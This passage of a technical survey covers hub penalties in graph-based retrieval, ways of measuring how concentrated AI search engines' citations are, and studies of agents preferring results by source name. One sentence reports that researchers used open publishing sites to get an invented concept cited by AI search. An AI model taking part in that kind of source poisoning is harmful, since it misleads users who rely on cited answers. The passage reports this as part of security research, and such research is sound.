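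If "United States" is the most frequent entity, appearing in 20 candidate sentences, and "Gabriel Lippmann" appears in 4, their hub values are 1 and 0.2. The system subtracts a multiple of the hub value from the connection's score, whereas LiteRAG multiplies the score by its penalty.

Counting an entity's mentions within the candidates adapts the penalty to the question. An entity with thousands of connections in the full collection gets only a small penalty if few candidates mention it. But when the question is about Marie Curie, her name will probably be among the most frequent and so get a large penalty. Deng and colleagues therefore allow a smaller penalty for entities that appear in the question, an exception that LiteRAG's formula doesn't have.

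PAGE-RAG's answer score averaged 65.0 over three sets of multi-step questions, compared with 58.0 for the embedding search that supplied its candidates. The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain, 3.3 points. When Deng and colleagues removed the hub penalty along with the reward for specific entities, the score dropped to 51.7, below that of the plain embedding search. Removing any of three other groups of signals also lowered the score to between 48 and 53. The scoring formula most likely works badly when any part is missing, so the 13-point drop is a poor estimate of what the hub penalty contributes.

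Other systems apply a penalty only when they choose where the walk starts. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) divides an entity's score by the number of chunks connected to it. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) divides the starting weight of each entity type by log(degree + 1), and *TERAG* (2025) gives starting nodes less weight the more often they occur in the collection. These penalties make the walk less likely to start at a hub such as "United States", but it can still move there later.

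The penalties also differ greatly in strength:

| System | What the penalty affects | Multiplier at degree 2 | Multiplier at degree 50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* | Starting score | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 |
| *MemGraphRAG* | Starting weight | 0.91 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| *LiteRAG*, between regions | Each step of the search | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.1 |

An engineer who copies one of these formulas should therefore tune its strength on questions with known answers. Dividing a node's score by its degree could easily rank a well-connected entity too low when the user asked about that entity.

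### Designs that favour central nodes

Some designs favour central nodes on purpose. *NodeRAG* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses centrality to decide which entities get a written summary. It selects nodes in densely connected parts of the graph and nodes that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. A node of the second kind may be the only connection between two pieces of evidence, so penalising it could break the link between them.

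NodeRAG limits the harm hubs can do by using entity names only as entry points and connections. The search can pass through "Nobel Prize", but it returns text about related events, relationships or summaries rather than the name itself. The walk through the graph is also short, with two steps and a 50% chance of restarting, and short walks worked better than long ones in the paper's tests. NodeRAG answered 46.3% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 41.7% for Microsoft's GraphRAG, which summarises groups of related nodes, and 39.4% for plain RAG. The experiments didn't remove the summaries of central entities, so it's unclear how much those summaries helped.

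Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Hypergraph Indexing*, tested a system that ranks entities by five measures of how connected they are and writes summaries for the top ones. Without these hub summaries, the system's score on a set of questions from many fields fell slightly, from 83.2 to 81.7 out of 100. A language model assigned the scores.

Even this system limits the influence of hubs. It caps each measure at the 90th percentile so a few extremely generic entities don't distort the ranking. It also rejects any sequence of linked events in which one entity appears in two-thirds or more of the links.

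In *WildGraphBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six graph configurations and two ordinary search methods on long, messy web pages that Wikipedia articles cite. Their results give less support to the argument that central nodes help with broad summaries. The graph systems differ in many ways besides how they treat hubs, so the results bear more on the value of graphs than on that of central nodes.

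| Type of question | Number of questions | Plain embedding search | Best graph system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one source | 667 | 66.9% correct | 71.5% (HippoRAG 2) |
| Facts combined from several sources | 191 | 35.1% correct | 47.6% (Microsoft GraphRAG, global mode) |
| Summary of a section | 339 | F1 score of 15.8 | F1 score of 14.6 (LightRAG) |

The graph systems had their clearest advantage on questions that combined several sources. On summaries, plain search did slightly better than the best graph system, although every method scored poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that graph systems lose details when they extract entities and condense the text.

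The summary test required all the facts in one section of a Wikipedia article, so an accurate overview of the main themes would still score low. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the judge rated qualities such as logic and readability, on which an overview would score higher. Summaries built around central nodes may therefore suit a user who wants the main themes, but not one who needs complete coverage.

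### Choosing by type of question

For a question about one fact, such as whether a named policy covers treks above 4,000 metres, plain embedding search is the sensible starting point. Only one of the six graph configurations in *WildGraphBench* beat it on such questions. If the entities are obscure, it makes sense to add BM25 or train the retriever on similar questions.

A graph with a hub penalty is better suited to questions that need a chain of facts. To find out which regulator supervises the company behind a policy, the search has to go from the policy to the company, then to the regulator. A generic node such as "insurance" offers hundreds of other routes. For such questions, the auditor should measure how often the search finds every link, because finding most of them may not be enough for an answer.

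The penalty should be weak or absent when the question is about the well-connected entity. Someone who asks how travel insurance rules differ across the United States needs the "United States" node. For a question about the main themes of a large collection, central nodes are a reasonable basis for summaries, but the engineer should check that the summaries do better than plain search on the details users need.

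Most systems receive a mix of these questions, so the auditor should test each type with and without the penalty and report the results separately. If the penalty improves answers that need a chain of facts but harms overviews, the engineer can apply it only to the first type. The system must then reliably recognise the type of question before the search starts, and the auditor should test this step too.

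## Measuring the concentration of citations in AI search

Most of the tests described so far require access to the index or the graph. An outsider who audits a public AI search engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search, usually sees only the answer and its citations. Counting these citations shows which sites the engine relies on and how unequally it cites them. The counts are hard to interpret without a well-chosen set of questions and a baseline.

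### Collecting the citations

1. Fix the questions before looking at any answers, and include several types.
2. Ask each question several times, each time in a new session, with the same dates, location and kind of interface for every engine.
3. Reduce each cited address to its registered domain, merge different addresses of the same site, and record who owns each domain.
4. Calculate the top-N share (the fraction of citations that go to the N most cited sources), the Gini coefficient and the HHI. Do this once by domain and once by owner, and give each figure a margin of error.
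5. Make the same calculations for a baseline, such as ordinary search results for the same questions or visits to the same sites.

The choice of questions can affect how concentrated the citations are. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to four Chinese AI assistants and collected 160,860 citations. They work for a company that monitors AI search commercially. For 95.3% of the questions, the most cited domain received less than 30% of the citations. It received half or more for only 0.8%. High concentration was more common for questions with a definite answer, such as how to apply for public rental housing in Zhengzhou.

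Repeated runs matter because the same question can bring up different sources each time. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources from two runs of the same 100 questions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The average was 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews (the summaries that Google shows above its results) and 0.46 for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Citations also vary with the interface. Zhen and colleagues found that the app and the website of the same assistant shared only about half their cited domains.

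The auditor also has to decide what to count. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, distinguishes a domain's citation share from its prevalence:

share = citations to the domain / all citations

prevalence = answers that cite the domain / all answers

If ten answers contain five citations each, a site cited five times in one answer and a site cited once in each of five answers both have a 10% share of citations, but the first has a prevalence of 10% and the second has a prevalence of 50%. The HHI is calculated from shares, while prevalence is closer to how often a user would come across the site.

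### Sampling error in citation shares

Sielinski, who works for a firm that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, sent 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World received 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals overlap, so the data don't establish which site the engine cites more. Across the topics and engines in the study, intervals usually overlapped when two domains' shares differed by less than 5 to 7 percentage points.

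These intervals come from the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. With 200 questions, the auditor draws 200 at random from that set, allowing repeats, then recalculates the shares. The auditor does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It's better to draw whole questions, with all their runs, than single citations, because citations from the same answer tend to be similar and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

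Two shares can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, so the auditor should also bootstrap the difference between them. For the two running sites, a rough calculation from the widths of their intervals puts the difference between −0.5 and 7.5 percentage points. That range includes zero, which supports Sielinski's reading.

Measured citation concentration can vary because the engine may cite different pages when it receives the same question again, and because a different set of questions would give a different result. Running the same 20 questions ten times reduces only the first kind of variation. If the budget allows 600 answers, it is better to run 200 questions three times each than 20 questions thirty times each.

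### Comparing equal numbers of citations

AI search engines differ greatly in how often they cite sources. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same 120 questions to ten platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied 6,264 of these citations, while Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, supplied 782. Concentration measures change with the number of citations, even if an engine's method of choosing sources stays the same.

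The Gini coefficient tends to rise as citations accumulate, if the auditor counts only domains that the engine cited at least once. Each of those domains has at least one citation, which limits how unequal the counts can be. For n citations to U different domains,

G < 1 − U/n

The table gives this upper limit for five of the platforms that Liu and colleagues tested. Wenxin is Baidu's assistant.

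| Platform | Citations | Different domains | Citations per domain | Upper limit on Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6,264 | 2,325 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | 1,512 | 854 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Wenxin | 1,451 | 265 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek | 970 | 652 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Qwen | 782 | 247 | 3.2 | 0.68 |

DeepSeek's coefficient could not have exceeded 0.33 in this sample, however the engine divided its citations among those 652 domains. With ten times as many questions, the engine would cite many of the same domains again, and the limit would rise.

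The HHI has the opposite bias. If the citations are independent draws, the average HHI of a sample of n citations is

HHI + (1 − HHI)/n

where HHI is the engine's true value. Suppose the true value is 0.01, the same as for 100 equally cited sources. A sample of 100 citations would give about 0.02 on average, which looks like 50 sources, while a sample of 1,000 would give 0.011, or about 91. The auditor can remove this bias by calculating (n × HHI − 1)/(n − 1) from the sample's HHI. Citations within an answer aren't truly independent, so some bias will remain.

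Small samples also inflate the top-N share. In a sample of 100 citations, the top 20 domains hold at least 20% even if every citation goes to a different site. Splitting one study's citations into smaller groups also has this effect. DeepSeek's top 20 domains received 20.5% of its citations overall, but when Liu and colleagues split the questions into four types, every platform's top-20 share was at least 25.6% for every type. Each type has its own leading sites, but part of the increase comes from the smaller samples, since each type has only about a quarter of the citations.

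A fair comparison takes the same number of citations from each engine, spread over the same questions. For Grok and Qwen, the auditor could keep only the questions that both engines answered with at least six citations, draw six at random from each answer, and average the results over a thousand such draws. Drawing whole answers until the totals match would be worse, because at 52 citations per answer, 782 citations would cover only 15 of Grok's questions. The full counts are still worth reporting separately, because Grok's users see the longer lists.

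### Concentration across the whole web

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the share of citations going to the top 20 domains was lowest for DeepSeek, at 20.5%, and highest for Wenxin, at 70.8%. Each platform answered each question only once, and the comparison doesn't correct for differences in the number of citations per platform. The unequal counts can't explain such a large gap, though. Wenxin and ChatGPT had nearly the same number of citations, but Wenxin cited 265 domains and ChatGPT cited 854. Qwen cited 247 domains, while DeepSeek, with slightly more citations, cited 652.

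Language could be part of the reason, since about 94% of the domains that Wenxin cited had Chinese titles, compared with 24% for ChatGPT. But it can't be the whole reason, because Tencent's assistant Yuanbao also cited mostly domains with Chinese titles (76%) and still spread 1,213 citations over 581 domains.

The platforms also cited different sites most often. Their top-20 lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.201, about what two lists would have if they shared six or seven domains. Google's AI search and Grok were much more similar, with eight of their top ten domains in common. Averages across platforms can therefore hide a site's dominance on one of them. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations but appeared on no other AI platform's list of cited sources.

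Ownership probably explains some of this. Liu and colleagues counted how often each assistant cited sites that belong to its parent company, then compared this with how often the other platforms cited the same sites:

| Assistant | Parent company | Citations to the parent's sites | Compared with other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 times as high |
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 times as high |
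| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 times as high |

All the platforms answered the same questions, and the parent's sites were equally popular whichever platform was answering, so neither the questions nor the sites' popularity can explain differences this large. But an assistant may have better access to its parent's pages, in which case the difference would arise in the search rather than when the model chooses between results.

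Zhen and colleagues also found large differences between Chinese assistants, and they had enough citations to make the small-sample bias in the HHI negligible. In the Doubao app, one domain received 28.6% of the citations. That domain contributed 0.082 of the app's HHI of 0.094, which is equivalent to about 11 equally cited sources. DeepSeek's top domain received about 5% of its citations, and DeepSeek's HHI was about 0.01, equivalent to about 100 equally cited sources.

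These figures are compatible with the low concentration that Zhen and colleagues found for individual questions. If an assistant cites ten sources per answer and always takes two of them from the same site, that site receives a fifth of all citations without dominating any single answer. Operators of other sites see that the assistant strongly favours one site, but a user who reads only one answer sees a reasonable mix of sources.

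A single domain can also host many authors. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on between six and ten of each platform's ten most cited domains, such as YouTube and Reddit. Two hundred citations to YouTube may lead to two hundred different creators, so counting by domain can make an engine seem to rely on fewer authors than it does. Open publishing also matters for security, because a new account can publish on many of these sites within minutes. Liu and colleagues later used this route to get an invented concept cited.

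English-language engines also cite a few sites often and a very long list of others rarely. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of all the domains received only one. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, as might be expected for questions about vaccines, tariffs and sea levels.

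The Gini coefficient was 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. ChatGPT cited about twice as many different pages as Gemini, so its larger sample may explain part of its higher value. Pooling all four engines gave 0.68, higher than any single engine. Pooling adds together the citations to a site that all four engines cite, while a site that one engine cited once still has only one citation.

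### News citations

Citations can be much more concentrated when only news sites are counted. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

| Provider | Share of top 20 outlets | Gini coefficient | Different outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
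| OpenAI | 67.3% | 0.83 | 707 |
| Google | 31.9% | 0.69 | 881 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 0.77 | 1,430 |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press received 12.2%. The shares of the top 20 outlets give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 0.08, which is what 12 equally cited outlets would give.

Whether Google's or Perplexity's citations are more concentrated depends on the measure. Google's top 20 outlets took a slightly larger share, but Perplexity had a higher Gini coefficient. Yang attributes this to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice, which make the distribution more unequal without increasing the leading outlets' share. The top-20 share and the HHI are better measures of whether a few publishers dominate, because the Gini coefficient can rise when an engine cites more small outlets, which most people would call more diversity.

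Yang's study has no baseline, so it can't show whether readers or ordinary search engines would have chosen a wider range of outlets. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used web traffic as a baseline. For each country and AI system, Carragher divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of visits, both calculated over the same news outlets. A ratio of 1 means citations are as concentrated as visits.

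Many outlets share an owner, so the study repeated the calculation with outlets grouped by owner. Suppose five outlets each receive 20% of the citations. The HHI by outlet is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one company owns three of them, the HHI by owner is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. In the data on visits, grouping by owner raised the HHI by a median factor of 1.30. The table gives the median ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI across countries, with 95% intervals.

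| System | By outlet (76 countries) | By owner (53 or 54 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 (1.65–2.56) | 1.79 (1.49–2.00) |
| Copilot | 1.60 (1.38–1.86) | 1.33 (1.13–1.57) |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 (1.36–1.73) | 1.34 (1.14–1.46) |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 (1.22–1.63) | 1.33 (1.16–1.58) |
| Grok | 1.23 (1.09–1.38) | 1.11 (1.02–1.31) |

Citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems, both by outlet and by owner. The ratios of citation concentration to visit concentration are smaller by owner, partly because visits are already more concentrated by owner than by outlet. The absolute gap was larger by owner (0.060 on the HHI's scale from 0 to 1) than by outlet (0.045). But only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news domains had a known owner, so the owner figures are based on less data and fewer countries.

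Some of the excess may come from the method. Each answer cites few sources, while visits number in the millions, so the citation figures have more small-sample bias. In a country with 100 recorded citations, this bias would add nearly 0.01 to the HHI, about a fifth of the average gap by outlet. Carragher acknowledges that a system that cites few sources may unavoidably look more concentrated than traffic. The effect also shrank when the analysis included more outlets per country.

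The same data show that citations can be concentrated on outlets that aren't the most popular. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. Across outlets, each system's citation ranking had a median correlation of 0.51 with the traffic ranking, while the rankings of two AI systems had a correlation of 0.65. If traffic were all that two systems had in common, their correlation would be about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. So something besides traffic must also lead the systems to cite the same outlets. It may be a shared preference, but all five counts come from questions in one collection, and similar questions naturally lead to similar outlets.

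### How popular the cited sites are

Ordinary Google results are a closer baseline than traffic, because Google answers the same questions. Kirsten and colleagues compared them with five AI search systems on 4,706 questions in September 2025. Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular domains, included 89% of the domains in Google's results, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. Among the domains on the list, the median rank was 2,352 for Google and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar, with higher numbers meaning less popular sites.

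GPT-4o with a search tool was an exception, with a median rank of 1,124. It tended to link to more popular sites than Google did, except on questions about products. However, it could answer without searching, and usually did. It averaged 0.25 links per answer, so its median describes only the minority of questions where it searched. It also had the largest share of domains missing from the list, at 19%, and the median excludes those. Counting them as unpopular would raise its median rank by more than it would raise Google's. The GPT-4o results also changed considerably between two runs two months apart, so a single median is limited evidence.

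Grossman and colleagues ran a larger comparison in December 2025, using 7,439 questions for which ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned sources. Each averaged about nine sources per question, so differences in the number of sources do not seriously distort the comparison.

| System | All sources from the 1,000 most popular domains | First source from those domains |
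|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 32.6% |

Across all sources, AI Overviews hardly differed from ordinary search, but the difference was much larger for the first source listed, which users are most likely to notice. Pooling all positions would therefore hide most of the difference.

For Gemini, part of the gap exists because some well-known sites block it from using their content, not because it favors obscure sites. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times*. All of them block Google-Extended, a setting that lets sites keep their content out of Gemini's training and its cited answers. Facebook, Yelp and Tripadvisor block it too. Blocking may also help explain why Gemini had the most concentrated news citations in Carragher's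 study, since its citations would go to fewer outlets.

To separate these influences, Grossman and colleagues ran a regression that compared sources for the same question and accounted for blocking, popularity and type of site. Both AI systems were still less likely than ordinary search to cite popular domains, and the difference was greatest for domains ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They were also less likely to cite government and educational sites. However, AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google sites more often than ordinary search did, much as the Chinese assistants favoured their parent companies.

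Zhen and colleagues tested whether a site's standing affects how much of its content reaches the answer. They scored each site on its age, registration and performance in conventional search, and had a language model judge how much each answer used each cited page. Answers drew heavily on about 16% of the pages from the lowest-scoring sites and 14% of those from the highest-scoring ones. In this data, a strong position in conventional search gave a page no advantage once the assistant had cited it. The result doesn't cover pages the assistant never cited, where a site's standing could have mattered more.

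Google's ranking rewards links and authority, so it isn't a neutral baseline either, and sources less popular than Google's results can still be very popular. A site ranked 5,647th in the world has a large audience, and more than a quarter of Gemini's sources came from the top 1,000. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so anyone auditing a current system should repeat the comparison before relying on these figures.

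### AI-generated pages among the less-cited sites

Citing less popular sites brings in pages that few people have checked. Allaham and Diakopoulos managed to download 19,154 of the pages that the four engines cited and ran the text through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated or likely to be. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

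The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but contained only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The other AI-generated pages were on less-cited sites, often with just one per site. Of the four engines, Copilot had the least concentrated citations and the largest share of AI-generated pages, while ChatGPT had the most concentrated citations and the smallest share. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini and Perplexity don't fit this one, but the comparison gives a reason not to treat low concentration as a sign of quality.

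The detector's errors probably make 16% an underestimate. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people before 2022. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried it on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31.4% of them, assuming that AI really had written them all. It might make other kinds of mistakes on marketing or health pages, which weren't in the test. An AI-generated page can still be accurate, so an auditor would need to check the pages' claims separately.

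### Questions about famous and obscure subjects

The popularity of the subject also affects concentration. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI search systems to compare pairs of brands. Half of the 216 questions were about famous pairs such as Nike and Adidas, and half were about more specialised pairs such as the coffee-equipment brands Aeropress and Chemex. The unique-domain ratio, which measures how many different sites the answers drew on, was 74.2% for the famous brands and 68.6% for the specialised ones.

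The overlap with Google's top ten results also rose by three to four percentage points for most systems when the brands were specialised. Chen and colleagues suggest that fewer sites cover such brands, so different engines end up with the same reviews and discussions. If so, citations would be concentrated even if the engines had no preference for popular sites. The questions about specialised brands also tended to name a use, such as "for coffee", which could by itself narrow the choice of sources.

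The AI engines shared few sources with Google. On 1,000 questions asking for rankings of products and services, their average overlap with Google's top ten domains ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. These figures don't measure which sources are better.

### Few sites, but not the most visited ones

AI citations can be more concentrated than traffic and still go to less popular sites. Suppose four news outlets receive 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of a country's visits, and an AI system gives them 10%, 60%, 15% and 15% of its citations. The HHI is 0.28 for visits and 0.415 for citations, so the citations are about 1.5 times as concentrated. But most of them go to an outlet with half as many visits as the most popular one.

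The studies appear to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Carragher compared citations with visits, many of which come from people who open a news site out of habit, without a question in mind. Kirsten et al. and Grossman et al. compared citations with Google's results for the same questions. An engine's citations could easily be more concentrated than visits and still favor popular sites less than Google's results do. To find out whether AI search concentrates news citations more than ordinary search does, an auditor would need to calculate the HHI of Google's news results for the same questions and the same number of links.

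Measured concentration also depends on which questions and sites a study includes. Yang counted only citations to news outlets, which leaves out the encyclopaedias, shops and forums that receive most of the other citations. When Liu and colleagues asked about current events but counted every kind of site, the median top-20 share was 30.7%, compared with 46.8% for product questions. Language can change the result for the same outlets. In conversations that Carragher analysed, 16.7% of citations to a country's outlets went to state-controlled media when users wrote in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they wrote in English. Russia and China accounted for most of that difference.

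Other differences come from the systems themselves. Wenxin and ChatGPT answered the same questions with a similar number of citations, but one used three times as many domains as the other. Assistants cite their parent companies' sites far more than competing assistants do, and Gemini leaves out publishers that block it. All of these affect concentration even if the model does not favor sites for their popularity.

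None of these counts measures relevance, so the 20 domains that receive 70.8% of Wenxin's citations might have the best available pages or might displace better ones. To find out, the auditor can sample questions and have people grade both the pages the engine cited and the pages the baseline search found but the engine left out, with site names hidden. If the cited pages are as good as the others, the concentration matters more to publishers than to users. If they are worse and come from better-known sites, a popularity shortcut is a plausible explanation, which the auditor can test by swapping source names.

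## Testing whether an agent chooses by source name

A source-name test shows whether an agent would still choose an item if it came from a different site. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published the most thorough study so far, which used both matched comparisons and name swaps.

Twelve models received 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. Each agent wrote its own search query and received up to ten web results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. It could select any number of results but couldn't open the pages. Most of the models were small or low-cost versions, such as GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.7-Flash.

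### Rating the sources

Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated the order of each list. A model judged whether results met the requirements, and its judgments matched people's 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. For each position in the list, the researchers checked whether the agent selected item A when A was there, and item B when B was there. They scored the position 1 if the agent selected only A, −1 if it selected only B, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

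A site's average outcome would still depend on its opponents. A site that mostly competed with sites the agent rarely selects would look good. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings and allows for the strength of each opponent. Each site gets a rating β. For items from sites A and B, the probabilities of the outcomes 1, −1 and 0 are proportional to

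e^(β_A), e^(β_B) and ν e^((β_A + β_B)/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. The average site has a rating of 0. A site's preference score τ is the expected difference between the selection rates of its items and the average site's items:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

Suppose a site has a rating of 0.4 and ν is 2. Then e^0.4 is 1.492 and e^0.2 is 1.221, so τ = 0.492 / (1.492 + 1 + 2.443), or about 0.10. The agent selects only this site's item in 30% of comparisons and only the average site's item in 20%, and the other half are ties. The agent therefore selects this site's items at a rate 10 percentage points higher than the average site's.

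Song and colleagues call a site preferred if its rating is significantly above average, dispreferred if significantly below, and neutral otherwise. About 85% of ratings were neutral, in many cases probably because the site appeared too rarely to give a clear result.

### Preferred sources against better items

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three kinds of search. For the four most common sites in each kind, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed, and only two of these 12 sites were preferred by at least one model and avoided by another.

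To see whether agents also passed over better items, Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met exactly one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median across models and kinds of search.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent selected the worse item |
|---|---|---|
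| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

The gap between 68% and 2% probably overstates the harm to users. In the shopping searches, the sites that most models avoided included YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. Someone who wants to buy a shirt would probably rather have a shop's product page that leaves out one detail than a video that mentions every detail. The judging model checked the listed requirements, which didn't include being able to buy the item from the page.

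Comparisons with neutral sites also suggest that avoidance of dispreferred sites affects choices more than attraction to preferred ones. Most models chose a worse item from a neutral site over a better one from a dispreferred site more often than they chose a worse item from a preferred site over a better one from a neutral site.

### Hiding and swapping the names

To find out how much the name itself mattered, Song and colleagues hid the sites' names and addresses in the same result lists, then restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text. From the fully hidden version to the original, scores rose by an average of 5.8 points for preferred sites and fell by 5.9 for dispreferred ones. In nine of the 11 models in this test, restoring the web addresses alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between preferred and dispreferred sites.

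That last figure helps rule out regression to the mean as an explanation. The researchers had identified the preferred and dispreferred sites from the original results, so some sites may have joined those groups partly by luck, and their scores would drift back towards average in any new run. But the fully hidden and address-only versions were both new runs, and most of the change was between them.

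A shift of about 6 points is small compared with typical scores of 15 or 18, although the two figures cover different sets of sites. Some of the preference therefore seems to come from the items themselves. One shop may describe its products more clearly than another, or a model may recognise a site from its writing.

Swapping the names gives more direct evidence because the items stay the same. Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site. They removed the site names from the text, showed each pair with its original web addresses and with the addresses swapped, and made the agent choose one item. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the agent chose an item when it had the preferred address.

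| Kind of search | Lowest of 12 models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Accommodation | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Research papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

A difference of 40 points means the agent chose an item 70% of the time under the preferred address and 30% under the other. The difference was positive in all 36 combinations of model and search, and statistically significant in 33.

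An address can also suggest what kind of page the item is on. A shirt at a Facebook address is more likely to be in a post than in a shop's catalogue, and these agents couldn't open the page to check. To isolate the effect of the name, an auditor should swap the addresses of two sites of the same kind, such as two shops or two booking sites.

### How a model can learn the shortcut

Training a model to pick better items can also make it prefer a particular source. In the experiment with invented shop names, the models came to favour the shop that had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. If that shop instead had the better product in only 20% of pairs, the models later chose it 24.5% to 28.5% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the split was even, they showed no preference. In every version, the training rewarded only choosing the product that met more requirements.

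Both invented names appeared in every training pair, so a difference in frequency can't explain the preference. An association with better products was enough to create it.

Real sites follow a similar pattern. Song and colleagues compared the preference scores of each model's 20 most common sites with the average share of requirements that each site's results met. The correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for research papers. The models may have learned from their training data which sites usually have suitable items, but the correlation can't prove this.

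The same kind of training can remove a preference. Before training, three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on 5,000 pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 18% to 25% of the time, so overcorrecting creates the opposite bias.

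### Filling in missing information

Agents also use the source to guess facts that a result leaves out. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither of the two results gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result over the eBay one because Walmart's prices are typically low. A person might reasonably do the same.

Song and colleagues tested two remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements. The first was to add the same acceptable price to both products. The second was to change what the agent assumed about the shops. In one prompt, they told the agent that a web address has no relation to price, and in another, that the less preferred shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often the agent chose the preferred shop's product.

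| Model | No change | Same price added | Told that the address has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

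Adding the price made a large difference for the two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, but Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop 93.6% of the time. So a missing price explains only part of the preference, and for some models only a small part.

Telling the agent that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect. The other prompt worked in every model, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false. It also requires the developer to know in advance which shop the model avoids. Supplying the facts is better where possible. An agent that can open pages could look up the price itself, so its preference might be weaker than in these tests.

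### Identical content under different names

Song and colleagues used real search results, which always differ in some way. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, avoided this problem by presenting news stories, papers and products with the same meaning under different source names. The 12 models they tested were older and mostly small.

The models' preferences usually suited the subject. When they recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% if it was computer vision. A model that only followed famous names would have favoured NEJM for both. In the shopping test, the models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The exceptions included papers on computational linguistics, where the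 models ranked the mathematics and physics journal *Symmetry* above WMT, a specialist conference on machine translation.

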